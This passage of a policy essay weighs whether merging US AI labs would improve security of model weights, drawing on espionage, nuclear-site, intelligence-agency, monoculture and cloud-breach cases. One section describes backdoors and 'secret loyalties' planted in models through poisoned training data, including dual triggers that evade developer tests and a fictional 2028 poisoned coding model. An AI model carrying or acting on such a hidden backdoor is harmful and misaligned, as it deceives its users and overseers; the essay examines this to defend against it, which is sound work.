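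Four of the five spies in the table worked at Los Alamos, which had only a tiny share of the project's workforce. Compartmentalisation kept most of the project's half million workers from learning anything very useful to a spy, but it gave little protection against Fuchs or Hall, whose jobs required them to understand the bomb. A large AI project could probably keep its secrets from builders, technicians and office staff in the same way, but the researchers who design its models would still need to understand how the models work.

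### What the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Estimates of the time espionage saved are often around one or two years, though some historians think it was less, because the Soviet Union was also short of uranium. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says the spies' reports kept Soviet scientists from pursuing approaches that didn't work, so they needed only a fraction of the American project's time, money and manpower.

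Haynes may be right about the time, but his claim about manpower is doubtful. Wellerstein mentions estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, at least as many as worked on the American one during the war. The Soviet Union still had to build its own mines, reactors and factories, even though it knew the design.

Stolen algorithmic insights are like the bomb's design, because the thief still has to build something with them, while stolen weights are more like a finished bomb that the thief can copy for free. China already has computers that can run a stolen model, so it might be using one within days of the theft. A comparable security failure would therefore probably do more damage to an AI project than it did to the Manhattan Project.

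### Would several bomb projects have leaked less?

Suppose the government had divided the 4,000 people at Los Alamos among four rival laboratories, each designing a complete bomb. At the same rate of leaking, there would still have been about four spies, and one good spy was enough for the Soviet Union to get a design. With one laboratory or four, the chance of losing a bomb design would have been about 98 percent. To reduce it to 50 percent, the government would have had to limit access to the designs to about 700 people in total. Los Alamos evidently didn't do that, though a single project could perhaps have done it more easily than four.

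Fuchs's career is evidence that a merger can make leaks worse. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, he began spying in Britain and came to Los Alamos with the British team. Britain had its own bomb programme until it joined forces with the United States in 1943. If the two countries had stayed apart, Fuchs would have had only British secrets to give away. The merger put a spy whom British security had missed inside the larger project, and the Americans largely relied on British assurances about him. A merged AI project would likewise take on the staff of every lab that joined it, including any spies the least careful lab had missed.

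On the other hand, a shared counterintelligence service helped. The Soviet agent in Chicago was probably following up information from Berkeley, and a service that covers both places is more likely to connect two such cases. But this didn't require a single employer. Universities ran the Manhattan Project's laboratories, companies ran its plants, and one government service watched them all. It could have done much the same for competing laboratories, provided they let its agents in.

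The project also kept its secrets from the enemies it was most worried about. Its investigators looked into every suspicious breakdown but never traced any sabotage to an enemy agent, and they found no German espionage. It helped Groves that few people knew there was anything to attack. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't hide what it does, and even a single project that sold nothing would struggle to hide a merger of the country's most famous labs.

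### Moving nuclear material to fewer sites

The strongest historical evidence for fixed security costs comes from the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials in nuclear weapons. A site that holds enough for a bomb needs armed guards, fences, sensors and hardened buildings, whether it holds a little more than that or a hundred times as much. After the attacks of September 2001, the Energy Department required each site to be able to withstand a larger assault, which made small holdings look even more wasteful.

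Securing nuclear sites is expensive. The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, which processes and stores uranium, planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Congressional staff told ENR, a construction magazine, that building inside the most secure nuclear areas costs four to six times as much as building outside them.

In 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons, began planning to move as much of this material as possible to fewer places. It wanted to clear the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, among other sites. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimated that keeping the material there until 2012 would cost taxpayers an extra $160 million. POGO is a campaign group that wanted the material gone, so its figure may be too high. POGO also argued that nobody could protect the site properly because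 houses had spread right up to it.

Government inspectors also found significant weaknesses in Livermore's defences in April 2008, especially in the guards' ability to protect the lab's high-security nuclear material, according to *Nuclear Security* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) finished removing the material in 2012. The agency's head said the move would save money and make the site safer, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Completes Removal of High Security Special Nuclear Material from LLNL*.

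But the consolidation was slow. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) found that after nearly two years of planning, the responsible committee had drafted only two of its eight plans, and work across the whole complex had not begun. Livermore took about six years from the first plans to the last shipment, and the government had to keep guarding the site in the meantime. AI developers produce several generations of models in six years. If a merged AI project closed its surplus sites at that speed, the labs' old security arrangements would protect its most important models for most of the period that matters.

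The savings came from having fewer sites, not fewer organisations. The Energy Department owned Livermore's plutonium both before and after the move. Livermore kept designing weapons, as it had since 1952, when the government founded it to compete with Los Alamos. So the United States decided that two rival laboratories were worth paying for, but so many vaults were not. In the terms used earlier, it reduced a per-site cost without changing the per-project costs.

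AI developers would find it harder to copy this. A kilogram of plutonium is in one place at a time, and a laboratory can do much of its work without having any on site. But a company that serves a model to customers around the world keeps copies of the weights in many data centres, partly because one building can't hold enough chips. The lesson from Livermore applies best to models that a lab uses only internally or hasn't released yet.

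### Three protesters at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds most of the United States' highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on its wall. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes the guards' actions.

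Alarms went off as they should have. An officer inside the building checked the area with a camera but didn't notice the intruders in the picture. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance, since workmen often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car to take a phone call and noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* says this took 20 minutes.

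Most of the causes were neither expensive nor technically difficult to fix. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. Y-12 hadn't classed its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. The site was installing $85 million of security improvements without extra maintenance staff, and technicians had left old equipment broken while they installed the new equipment. Because false alarms were frequent, the guards may also have come to assume that any alarm was false.

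Y-12 had a single owner, but one contractor ran its alarms and cameras while another supplied the guards, and the two disagreed about what was urgent. Federal officials believed they couldn't order repairs as long as the contractor had recorded the fault and posted guards to compensate for it. Their reports on the site drew on the contractors' self-assessments and were consistently favourable. A merged AI project that hired separate companies to run its buildings, guards and networks could easily have the same problems.

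The inspector general could see how bad Y-12's practices were partly because there were other sites to compare it with. The Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles weapons, treated its cameras as critical. Similar sites reportedly repaired critical equipment within 24 hours, whereas an official at Y-12 gave a target of five to ten days. A government that oversees several AI labs can make such comparisons, which would be harder with only one project. But it would have to make them, and nobody had done so at Y-12 before the break-in.

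The protesters never got into the building and may have had no chance of doing so. Y-12 might still have stopped people who were trying to steal uranium, so the break-in is better evidence of how alert the guards were than of how safe the material was. Even under the scrutiny that followed, some people at the site didn't take security seriously. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that when inspectors arrived a month later to test what the guards knew, the test and its answers leaked.

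### Snowden and the administrators

An AI project's most valuable assets are files, so intelligence agencies are a closer comparison than a uranium store. These agencies also have nearly every protection a state can offer: deep background checks, lie detectors, classified computer networks and long experience of foreign spies. Their failures become public more often than their successes, and they may well keep most secrets better than any company could, but two of their failures were very large.

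Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run computers for the NSA in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents. He used ordinary tools for downloading web pages in bulk. The agency kept these tools on its secret networks so that administrators could move files over slow connections. The investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 hadn't spoken to his former supervisors at the CIA, who had repeatedly reprimanded him.

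The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) adds that Snowden misled colleagues to get their login details and searched their personal drives. It projects that repairing the damage will eventually cost billions of dollars. The committee interviewed neither Snowden nor his co-workers, and The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes the accuracy of the committee's full report.

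After Snowden leaked its files, the NSA drew up 40 measures to prevent another such loss, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven of the measures, which dealt with administrators and others with special access. It found that the agency had fully or partly carried out four and had not effectively carried out the other three.

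The NSA's security failures were rather basic. Before the leak, it didn't know how many people had special access to its systems. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. Its list of people allowed to copy data onto removable drives had become corrupted. The agency made people in both groups reapply, declared that their numbers had fallen, and then let the numbers grow. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

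The NSA replied that it was proud of how much it had improved in a short time while continuing its work, and that no single measure can remove the risk from insiders. This is fair, and the audit covered only the measures the auditors thought most important. But the NSA would help protect a single AI project, and three years after the worst leak in its history it was leaving server racks unlocked, which can't have been for lack of money.

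### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the files in spring 2016, and that the agency didn't learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

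The tools came from a software development network called DevLAN, which must have been a lot like the internal network of a frontier lab. Its programmers shared administrators' passwords, and there were no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. Old data stayed available to every user indefinitely, and the CIA hadn't put most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments. The task force called daily practice "woefully lax" and blamed a culture that had put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. The developers were under pressure to deliver more tools, though not because of competition from another agency.

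DevLAN had nevertheless passed its official checks and complied with every CIA requirement of the time. The agency monitored users on its main office network but exempted systems like DevLAN, which their users ran themselves, and no one officer had the authority to secure all its systems. So although one agency legally owned all these systems, it didn't protect them to one standard. A single AI project might likewise monitor its email closely but let its researchers run the training machines however they liked, particularly if it had promised them that freedom when recruiting them.

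The theft also provides some evidence about whether large files are harder to steal. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called Gold, which held the finished versions of the tools. Gold was better protected than the rest, and at several terabytes it was also harder to take out. Model weights are about as large, so their size should make them similarly hard to steal. But the CIA's logs were so poor that it could only estimate the total loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. That range runs from a small fraction of a ten-terabyte model to three whole ones. Capping an enclave's network bandwidth also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

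The theft came almost three years after Snowden's disclosures. The task force admitted that the CIA had moved too slowly to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies. An agency whose hacking tools stay useful for years can perhaps survive such delays. A frontier lab, however, replaces its best model several times in three years, along with much of the software around it, so a control approved for the first of those models may no longer be running when the last one is finished.

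## One security design or many

A merged project would probably replace several labs' security designs with one. Its defenders could check that design more thoroughly, but any flaw they missed would expose everything the project owned. Computer scientists call a large group of systems with the same components a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply it to computers, in 1997.

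### The argument about Windows

In the early 2000s, nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this uniformity was itself dangerous. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, which copied themselves from machine to machine, spread fast because the same flaws were almost everywhere. Spare computers protect well against random breakdowns, but they don't help if the same attack can reach them too. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

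Geer and colleagues, however, treated unique and valuable computers differently, such as those that control an airport's flights, because a society can identify them and concentrate skilled people around them. They thought advanced societies had largely done this already, and worried more about the millions of ordinary machines whose owners knew nothing about security. A single AI project would be a unique target protected by specialists, so their argument applies less to the project as a whole than to the parts it buys from the same suppliers as everyone else.

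Schneier (2010), one of the paper's seven co-authors, later described three flaws in it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. First, computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety costs money, and one operating system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less expert people look after. Third, two varieties are little better than one. South American potato crops resist disease because farmers there plant hundreds of varieties, but nobody can run hundreds of operating systems. Five AI labs would give a country more variety than one project, but not much by this standard.

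### One theft or the loss of everything

Variety in security designs helps a thief, who needs to succeed at only one lab, but hinders a saboteur who wants to stop a whole country's frontier development. Suppose again that each of five labs has a 10 percent chance of falling to an attack. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights is 41 percent, as before, but the chance that a saboteur succeeds at all five is $0.1^5$, or 0.001 percent. If the labs are so alike that an attack works on all of them or none, both chances are 10 percent.

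Real labs are somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the chance that an attacker finds a flaw common to all five labs, and $r$ the chance that a given lab falls because of some weakness of its own. The chance that at least one lab falls is then

$$1-(1-s)(1-r)^5,$$

and the chance that all five fall is

$$s+(1-s)r^5.$$

In the table, $r$ shrinks as $s$ grows, so that each of the five labs always has a total risk of 10 percent.

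| Arrangement | At least one theft | Sabotage of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs with no common flaw | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five labs, 1% chance of a common flaw | 39% | 1% |
| Five labs, 5% chance of a common flaw | 28% | 5% |
| Five identical labs | 10% | 10% |
| One project with a risk of 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One project with a risk of 2% | 2% | 2% |

A 1 percent chance of a common flaw makes total loss a thousand times more likely but barely reduces the chance of a theft. So labs whose security designs overlap slightly have nearly all the disadvantages of variety and lose most of its protection.

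A single project is safer than the five labs against total sabotage only if its own risk is smaller than $s$. If the labs have a 1 percent chance of a common flaw and the project has cut its risk to 2 percent, the project is about 20 times less likely to suffer a theft but twice as likely to suffer total sabotage. Someone worried mainly about stolen weights should find this a good trade, but someone worried mainly about sabotage might not.

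The saboteur's figures assume that all the attacks happen before anyone can react. If the first victim notices and warns the others, they may have time to fix the flaw they share. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance. A single project has no rival to warn it, although a warning can't undo a theft that has already happened.

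### When uniformity helps

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Experts at a workshop to assess the plan advised the Air Force to go ahead, with precautions. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) explains the advice by dividing attacks into three kinds.

| Kind of attack | Weakness it exploits | Effect of making every machine the same |
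|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can get one setup right |
| Technology | A flaw in the software itself | Hurts, because every machine has the flaw |
| Trust | Machines that trust their neighbours too readily | Helps somewhat, because a mixed group gives the attacker more ways in |

Birman and Schneider believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, though the workshop had no data to confirm it. They added that a state is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works.

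Shared administrator passwords at the CIA and unlocked server racks at the NSA fit this view. Both were mistakes of configuration and routine, and one well-checked setup would have prevented them. Frontier labs at or below SL3 probably have many similar weaknesses, so for now they would gain more from copying a good design than from having different ones. As they approach SL5 and fix the simple mistakes, more of the remaining risk will come from flaws in the software and hardware they share, so having different designs would be more useful than it is today.

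The workshop also discussed a kind of variety that takes little effort to add. Windows Vista loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack that relied on finding something at a particular place would usually crash the machine instead of taking it over. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 256 chance of working on each machine. Against 1,000 machines, a saboteur who wants to control them all would get about four. A thief who needs only one would have a 98 percent chance of getting it by trying them all, though a long series of crashes should alert the defenders. Randomising memory doesn't help much against a saboteur who only needs the machines to crash.

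*Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) adds repair time to the problem. In its model, a network's owner can spend money on keeping attackers out, running a mix of software or repairing machines after an attack. Machines with the same flaw tend to fail together and then wait for the same repair team. Suppose five labs each need one day of work from one team of specialists. If they fail on separate occasions, they lose five days of work between them. If they fail together, the first lab loses one day, the second loses two, and so on up to five, for a total of 15.

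Chen, Kataria and Krishnan conclude that mixing different kinds of software is worthwhile under some conditions. They also conclude that an owner who considers only the convenience of compatible software will buy too much of one kind. Their model measures lost working time, so it applies to sabotage and accidents rather than theft.

### Separate teams make the same mistakes

Five labs with five security teams may not make five different sets of mistakes. In the 1980s some engineers assumed that two teams writing the same program would rarely go wrong in the same place. They had separate teams write the program, ran all the versions together and accepted the majority's answer.

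Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

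Six of the programs never failed, and every one was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that about 127 such cases would have occurred by chance.

The difference is much larger when many programs fail at once, which is the relevant comparison for five labs. Five or more programs failed together on 119 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened less than once in ten billion tests.

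About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some students remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The common faults turned up across both universities, not just among students at the same one. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They warned that their result came from a single problem. The programs also had at most about 1,000 lines, far fewer than a lab's training software.

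Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies in place of students. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. The other 21 often failed on the same cases. There were 429 cases on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

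Voting still helped a lot. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three programs, using a majority vote, failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several made.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 percent, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming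 language.

These experiments measured wrong answers rather than security flaws, but they are still a good reason to doubt that the chance of all five labs being breached could be as low as 0.001 percent, even if the labs shared no code. Voting helps with wrong answers because two sound programs can outvote a faulty one. It doesn't help with theft, since a thief who has copied one lab's work keeps it however secure the other labs are.

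### What the labs have in common

The labs share a great deal, including chips and cloud providers. Any lab that uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips has the gaps in memory protection that Thiergart and colleagues describe. Some labs also use other chips, such as Google's, which adds a little variety. Cloud companies serve more than one lab. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent computing from Amazon, which already supplied Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to rent from Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI.

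The labs also build on open-source software, which experts in RAND's 2026 study thought even amateurs might be able to tamper with. They may share suppliers of training data too. As far as is publicly known, the April 2026 breach through companies that label data for Anthropic affected only Anthropic's models, but a similar flaw at a supplier to several labs could expose them all. Choosing different suppliers isn't always enough, because two products can contain the same flawed component. *Software diversity for improved network security* therefore models variety by which flaws products share, rather than by how many products a network uses.

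AI is probably adding to the overlap. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite reports from big technology companies that AI writes 25 to 30 percent of their new code. They think it plausible that AI will soon write 95 percent of new code. If several labs use the same coding model, they may get the same flaws from it. The 2026 experiments suggest that the flaws will partly overlap even if each lab uses its own model.

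Labs don't publish complete lists of their components, so outsiders can't estimate $s$ with any confidence. It is probably well above 0.001 percent, and a 1 percent chance of a common flaw is plausible.

Some of the overlap is deliberate. For instance, labs that follow the SL5 draft will have similar networks and enclaves. By the earlier arithmetic, this should make theft less likely and total loss more likely. A common standard can specify what a defence must achieve and let each lab choose its own products, which preserves some variety. But Birman and Schneider warned that standards are a form of monoculture, because a flaw in the standard affects every product that follows it correctly.

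### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, computers at many of the world's airlines, hospitals and banks crashed within hours of one another. These organisations had separate security staff, but they had all bought security software from the same company, CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) explains that the company had sent its customers' Windows machines a faulty update. About 99 percent of the machines were back online after ten days.

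*The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Microsoft attributed the scale of the harm to the many critical services that used these machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. Machines running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*. An organisation with a mixture of systems therefore kept part of its network running, while two separate organisations that both relied on the affected system both went down.

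The outage was an accident, and nobody stole anything. But a saboteur who controlled a security supplier's updates could do similar damage to every AI lab that used them. Keeping the labs separate would not protect them. An air gap would help, because someone would have to carry the update in and could try it on a few machines first. Either a single project or a separate lab could use an air gap this way.

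### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 a Chinese spy group known as Storm-0558 exploited the fact that one company, Microsoft, guarded the email of many organisations. When somebody logs in to its email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail server lets in anyone whose pass has a valid signature. The group obtained one of these keys and signed its own passes.

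The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers used a single Microsoft key to read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in 2021. The key should not have worked for organisations' accounts, but a second flaw allowed it to open almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

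The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the break-in, because its security staff had written their own rule for spotting unusual access to mailboxes. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of what had happened, but when the board published its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

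The board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Y-12's inspectors made the same kind of comparison, which would be harder with a single AI project. Microsoft also had far more money for security than most of its customers, so the case is another reason to doubt that a large organisation will spend enough on security just because it can.

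The review doesn't show that the 22 organisations would have been safer running their own mail. Suppose each had a 10 percent chance of a break-in each year on its own, and a shared provider had a 2 percent chance of a break-in that exposed them all. An average of 2.2 organisations would then be exposed each year if they ran their own mail, and 0.44 if they shared the provider. The provider would be the better choice for most of them, even though one break-in could expose them all.

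The case for a shared provider is even stronger if all 22 organisations hold the same secret, as labs with similar models nearly do. The chance that at least one of them loses it is then 90 percent with separate mail systems and 2 percent with the provider. But the board also noted that cloud companies attract spies because so many customers depend on them, so the provider's risk may not stay at 2 percent.

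### Different locks on the same door

A single project can include some variety in its security design. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies the NSA's "Rule of Two" by requiring data travelling between sites to pass through encryption devices from two suppliers. If each device has a 10 percent chance of failing against a given attack, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If each device's 10 percent includes a 1 percent chance of a flaw common to both, the chance that both fail rises to 1.8 percent. If the devices are identical and always fail together, it is 10 percent.

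Two labs with the same 10 percent risk have a 19 percent chance of at least one theft. Variety helps with the encryptors because the thief has to defeat both, but it hurts with the labs because the thief needs to defeat only one. A project that wants to prevent theft should therefore put different products one behind another and keep machines that do the same job alike. A single project could do this better than five labs because its managers can choose all the products together.

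This kind of variety has limits. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base only "where feasible", and few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Even for encryptors, they leave open whether several in a row can protect a long-distance line from a leading state. Both devices must also pass the same government standard, so a flaw in the standard could affect both. And if the same employee sets up both devices, a single mistake or bribe could defeat them.

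Using two suppliers also can't replace having a second organisation with different managers. If a project's leaders decide that repairs can wait, as managers at Y-12 did with the broken camera, they may neglect both encryptors. Managers at another lab might fix the problem the same day. This gives no protection against a thief, who would target the lab that hadn't fixed it, but a saboteur can't count on finding the same neglect everywhere.

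### A model that no rival can check

Tampering with a model can do more damage the longer it stays hidden. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between damage that makes a model less capable, which ordinary tests should reveal fairly easily, and changes that make it work for the attacker. The simpler of these changes is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. A more advanced one, which they call a secret loyalty, would make the model look for ways to help the attacker without needing a trigger. They don't think current models are capable of that, but expect later ones may be.

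An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without breaking into a lab. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to backdoor both a small model and one about 20 times larger. In their fictional scenario set in 2028, Chinese spies poison a popular coding model so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer discovers this nine months later, and nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe.

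When there are several labs, users have a way to catch such a model. A bank could have one company's model write its code and another's review it, and the flaws would get through only if the reviewer missed them or had been compromised too. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of containing the spies' backdoor, and an uncompromised reviewer always catches the flaws. If one model does both jobs, the chance that flawed code gets through is 5 percent. With two independent models it is 0.25 percent, and with a 1 percent chance that the same poison got into both, it is about 1.2 percent.

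More labs also mean more models to poison. Under the same assumptions, and if the risks are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of five models has a backdoor. A country with five labs is therefore more likely to have a compromised model than a country with one, but users who check one model against another are more likely to discover it.

Rivals can also test each other's models before anyone relies on them. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models for signs of bad behaviour. Such tests are less reliable against a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as an American style of code and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's own tests won't set them off. A reviewer that reads the finished code doesn't need to know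 the trigger, because if it was present when the model wrote the code, the flaw will be in the code.

Shared training data weakens both checks. Labs collect much of their data from the same public websites, so the same 250 poisoned documents could end up in the training data of several models. Labs filter their data differently, which might keep the documents out of some models, but spies who learned how the filters worked could write documents that got through all of them.

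A single project could try to build its own rival by having a separate team train a second model on different data and forbidding anyone to work on both. Another copy of the first model couldn't serve as the check, because it would have the same backdoor. The second model would also have to be good enough to notice subtle flaws, which could make it almost as expensive as the first, and a government that had merged the labs to pool their computing power would be reluctant to use half of it on a check. The project could instead use an older model, or run a foreign model with published weights on an isolated machine. These would be cheaper, but a weaker model would miss more flaws.

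Competition provides this check only for models that other people can use. While Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal work, no rival could test it, and a backdoor in the model could have affected the company's research. Labs that keep their best models inside an SL5 network will have the same problem unless they let an outside tester in or bring another lab's model through the air gap to review the work.

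## Sharing the cost of security without merging the labs

Separate labs already share some security work, such as the SL5 draft. They could share much more without merging, but each way of sharing covers only some of the costs. For example, labs with a common standard would still have to pay for guards, and labs in a shared building would still have to check their own software.

### Common standards and tools

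A security standard lets labs share the cost of working out what they need to do. One group studies the threats and writes the requirements, and any number of labs can use them. Each lab still has to pay for its own engineers and buildings, and still loses time to the work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is laying the groundwork for one. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST has already published security guidance, and look for new threats. For example, the part of an AI data centre that connects to outside networks does much more than its equivalent in a supercomputer. The draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, is voluntary and covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and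 cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to related work. A lab could therefore follow all of its advice and still be vulnerable to a bribed technician.

RAND has a standard for SL3, which Jair Aguirre was due to present at a July workshop (NIST, 2026). SL3 isn't meant to stop a leading state, but outside reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic close to it, so labs could probably meet an SL3 standard much sooner than an SL5 one. The standard could also settle arguments about what the level means, since Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes some insiders whom RAND's SL3 covers.

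The SL5 Task Force is more ambitious. According to IST, it wants American labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A lab can keep working at full speed while it prepares. But it can switch that quickly only if it has already built the shielded rooms and bought suitable chips, and a document can't substitute for either. The lab also remains vulnerable to theft while it switches. If its risk of theft is 10 percent a year, it has about a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in six months and a 2.6 percent chance in three. The risk could be higher if a thief learned of the plan and acted sooner.

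Shared tools could save more money than shared documents. Nevo wants the NSA to develop better ways of auditing AI software and share them with the labs and cloud companies, and wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build on TRACTOR, its programme for translating C code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. This would reduce the cost of rebuilding each lab's training software, which is probably the most uncertain of the per-project costs.

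In the earlier example with high per-project costs, shareable work cost $2 billion, each project's own work cost $10 billion, and costs that grew with size came to $8 billion. Five labs paid a total of $60 billion when they shared what they could, and a merged project paid $20 billion. Suppose common tools turn half of each lab's own work into shared work. The five labs then pay $7 billion for shared work, $25 billion for their own work and $8 billion for costs that grow with size, or $40 billion in total. The merged project still pays $20 billion, so the tools halve the saving from a merger, from $40 billion to $20 billion.

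Nevo also proposes shared test sites where experts would try to break into AI hardware, a list of trusted suppliers, and possibly a national stockpile of critical parts. Some of this may be hard to share. The government has sometimes kept its anti-tampering technology secret, and a foreign intelligence service could buy and study any chip that used it. A flaw in a shared tool would also affect every lab that relied on it.

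### Binding rules

A standard protects only the labs that follow it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. Federal agencies or industry groups set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. Each system needed a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Where any of these was weak, fewer firms complied and gaps in security were more common.

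Nevo thinks labs may need exemptions from employment law to vet their staff properly, and points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules already provide a model. But government security programmes can lapse. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority for the federal programme to protect high-risk chemical plants expire, and inspections stopped.

Mitch and colleagues outline four approaches for AI and give their own judgement of each.

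| Approach | Labs it would cover | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law with enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Those that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
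| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to take part | Low | Low | Light |

Coverage probably matters even more than these ratings suggest. If four of five similar labs get certified and the fifth doesn't, a thief with one attempt can still choose the fifth. Only a legal requirement would cover a lab that didn't want to take part. In the version Mitch and colleagues describe, a developer would register its model and submit a security plan, inspectors would visit, and government hackers would test the defences. The regulator could suspend the operations of a lab that didn't comply.

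They also recommend proportionality, which means matching the requirements to a firm's level of risk and its capacity to meet them. These two criteria can conflict when a small lab has a frontier model, which is well worth stealing, but little money to protect it. If the regulator relaxes the requirements because the lab is small, the lab will be an obvious target for thieves. It would be safer to set the requirements by what the model can do and subsidise the labs that can't afford them.

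A law adds costs to each project, such as audits and quarterly risk reports, but domestic rivals have to accept the slowdown too. A voluntary agreement might also spread the slowdown across labs. A commenter on Forethought's essay mentions AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would coordinate the development of several AIs, for instance by training them at the same time on separate clusters.

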